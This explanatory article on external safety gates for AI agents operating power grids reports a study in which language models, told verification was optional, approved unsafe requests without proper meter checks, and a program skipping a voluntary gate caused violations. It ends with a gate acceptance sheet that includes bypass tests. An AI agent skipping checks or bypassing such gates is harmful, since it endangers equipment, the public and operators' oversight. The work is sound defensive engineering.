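The independent readings helped most when they could override the suspect ones. Xia also fed the same four readings into the program that estimates the grid's state, which averaged them with the false data. With both gates set to the same rate of false refusals, that version approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the direct recheck. At the reservoir, the equivalent check uses a pressure gauge at the base of the tank, wired separately from the level sensor. The gate holds a command if the depth calculated from the gauge leaves no room for the water the command would add, whatever the level sensor reports.

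Refusing 22% of safe requests is a lot, but the rate would be lower in normal use, because all the safe requests in the test were within 1% of the voltage limit. The recheck refused 56% of those in the quarter closest to the limit and only 1% of those in the quarter furthest from it. Xia suggests using the recheck only when the predicted margin is small. Adding meters also blocks safe requests. With 16 readings instead of four, the gate approved just 0.2% of unsafe requests but refused 37% of safe ones, because each extra meter adds another chance for a measurement error to push a reading across the limit.

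The refusal rate was also hard to set in advance. Settings that gave a 10% refusal rate on one half of the cases gave 15% to 18% on the other half. The two halves together had only 148 safe requests, so chance could explain much of the gap. This is another reason to use large test sets.

Evidence that is independent of one error may not be independent of another. When the grid records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the three phases, the simulation gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the independent gate still approved 12%. The independent gate used smart meters whose phase labels came from the same records, so its evidence was not fully independent of this error. On-demand meter readings take minutes, so this check suits a 15-minute dispatch step better than direct control of a pump. The study covers only one simulated feeder, at single moments rather than over time.

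### Whether the agent's own checks are enough

An agent with access to independent readings might do the checking itself. Xia tested three Claude language models that could read the smart meters before deciding on a request. They read the meters in 89% to 100% of cases without being told to. When the telemetry was falsified, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation.

Xia gives 2.1% as the upper limit for the true violation rate. But the 174 requests come from only 29 grid situations, each tested with three models and two versions of the falsified data. If the outcome depends mainly on the situation, the same calculation should use 29 cases instead of 174, which gives a limit of about 12%.

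When Xia added a note that verification wasn't required, two of the three models became less cautious. The smallest approved two unsafe requests without reading any meter, and the mid-sized model approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. The note didn't affect the largest model. Written instructions to check gave no clear improvement. With wrong phase labels, the three models caused five violations without the instructions and seven with them, a difference that could be due to chance. When Xia applied the independent gate to the models' decisions, it removed seven violations and added none.

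In another test, two of the models could call the gate as a tool. They did so in at least 93% of cases, and making the check compulsory didn't reduce violations, nearly all of which the gate had missed. A simple program that never chose to call the gate caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, although it then released no power. A utility can't know which kind of agent it will have after the next update, so the gate should run outside the agent and select its own meters.

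### The Department of Energy's testbed

Few utilities can build a simulator in which an agent, its tools and its data can all go wrong. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced one in July 2026, Stormbreaker, which evaluates language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology. CESER, the department's cybersecurity office, developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, an earlier testbed that the department set up to help utilities and suppliers assess AI models for the energy sector.

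Stormbreaker offers two kinds of test. In "configuration transfer", users change one or more components, such as the agent's instructions, tools or surroundings, and measure the effect. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario harder until the agent fails. Both would also suit a gate. Engineers could change the agent's instructions and see whether the gate's false-alarm rate moves, or increase a sensor error until the gate releases an unsafe command.

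The announcement describes tests of agents, not gates, and gives no results. It invites utilities to ask about demonstrations and collaboration. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Advances AI Cybersecurity for Critical Infrastructure* describes a related Sandia National Laboratories project, STAISYS, which evaluates AI in simulated energy infrastructure. Neither project can replace the false-alarm test on the utility's own records.

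### An acceptance sheet

The pass marks below are engineering proposals, not an official standard. They assume a gate with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% and one proposal every five minutes. The supplier can provide evidence but shouldn't sign any row. The manager responsible for the plant makes the final decision, and refuses the gate if any row fails unless another named safeguard covers the gap. After any recalibration, the utility should repeat the rows it affects.

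| Test | Pass mark | Evidence | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on later data | Upper 95% limit below 2%, with each burst of alarms counted as one event | At least 72 days from after calibration, with every flag reviewed | Process engineer |
| False alarms by regime | Below 2% in every common regime, and operator approval of commands in rare ones | The same log, divided by regime | Shift supervisor |
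| Detection | No more than one miss in 46 independent cases for each type of error | Real, staged and simulated errors at the frozen threshold, including replays and drifts | Process engineer and a tester from outside the project |
| Delay | First hold before the plant's deadline in at least 45 of 46 cases, and every decision within the control step | Timed replays on the installed hardware | Control engineer |
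| Effect on the plant | No extra violations on days without errors, and no more than one failure in 46 errors that would otherwise reach the equipment | Paired simulator runs with and without the gate | Operations manager |
| Shared false inputs | No more than one unsafe command released in 46, for each input that the agent and the gate share | A list of where every input comes from, and simulator runs with each shared input wrong | Cybersecurity lead and process engineer |
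| Bypass and failure of the gate | No command reaches the equipment by another route, and the fallback starts whenever the gate stops | Network test and staged outage on a test installation | Control engineer and cybersecurity lead |
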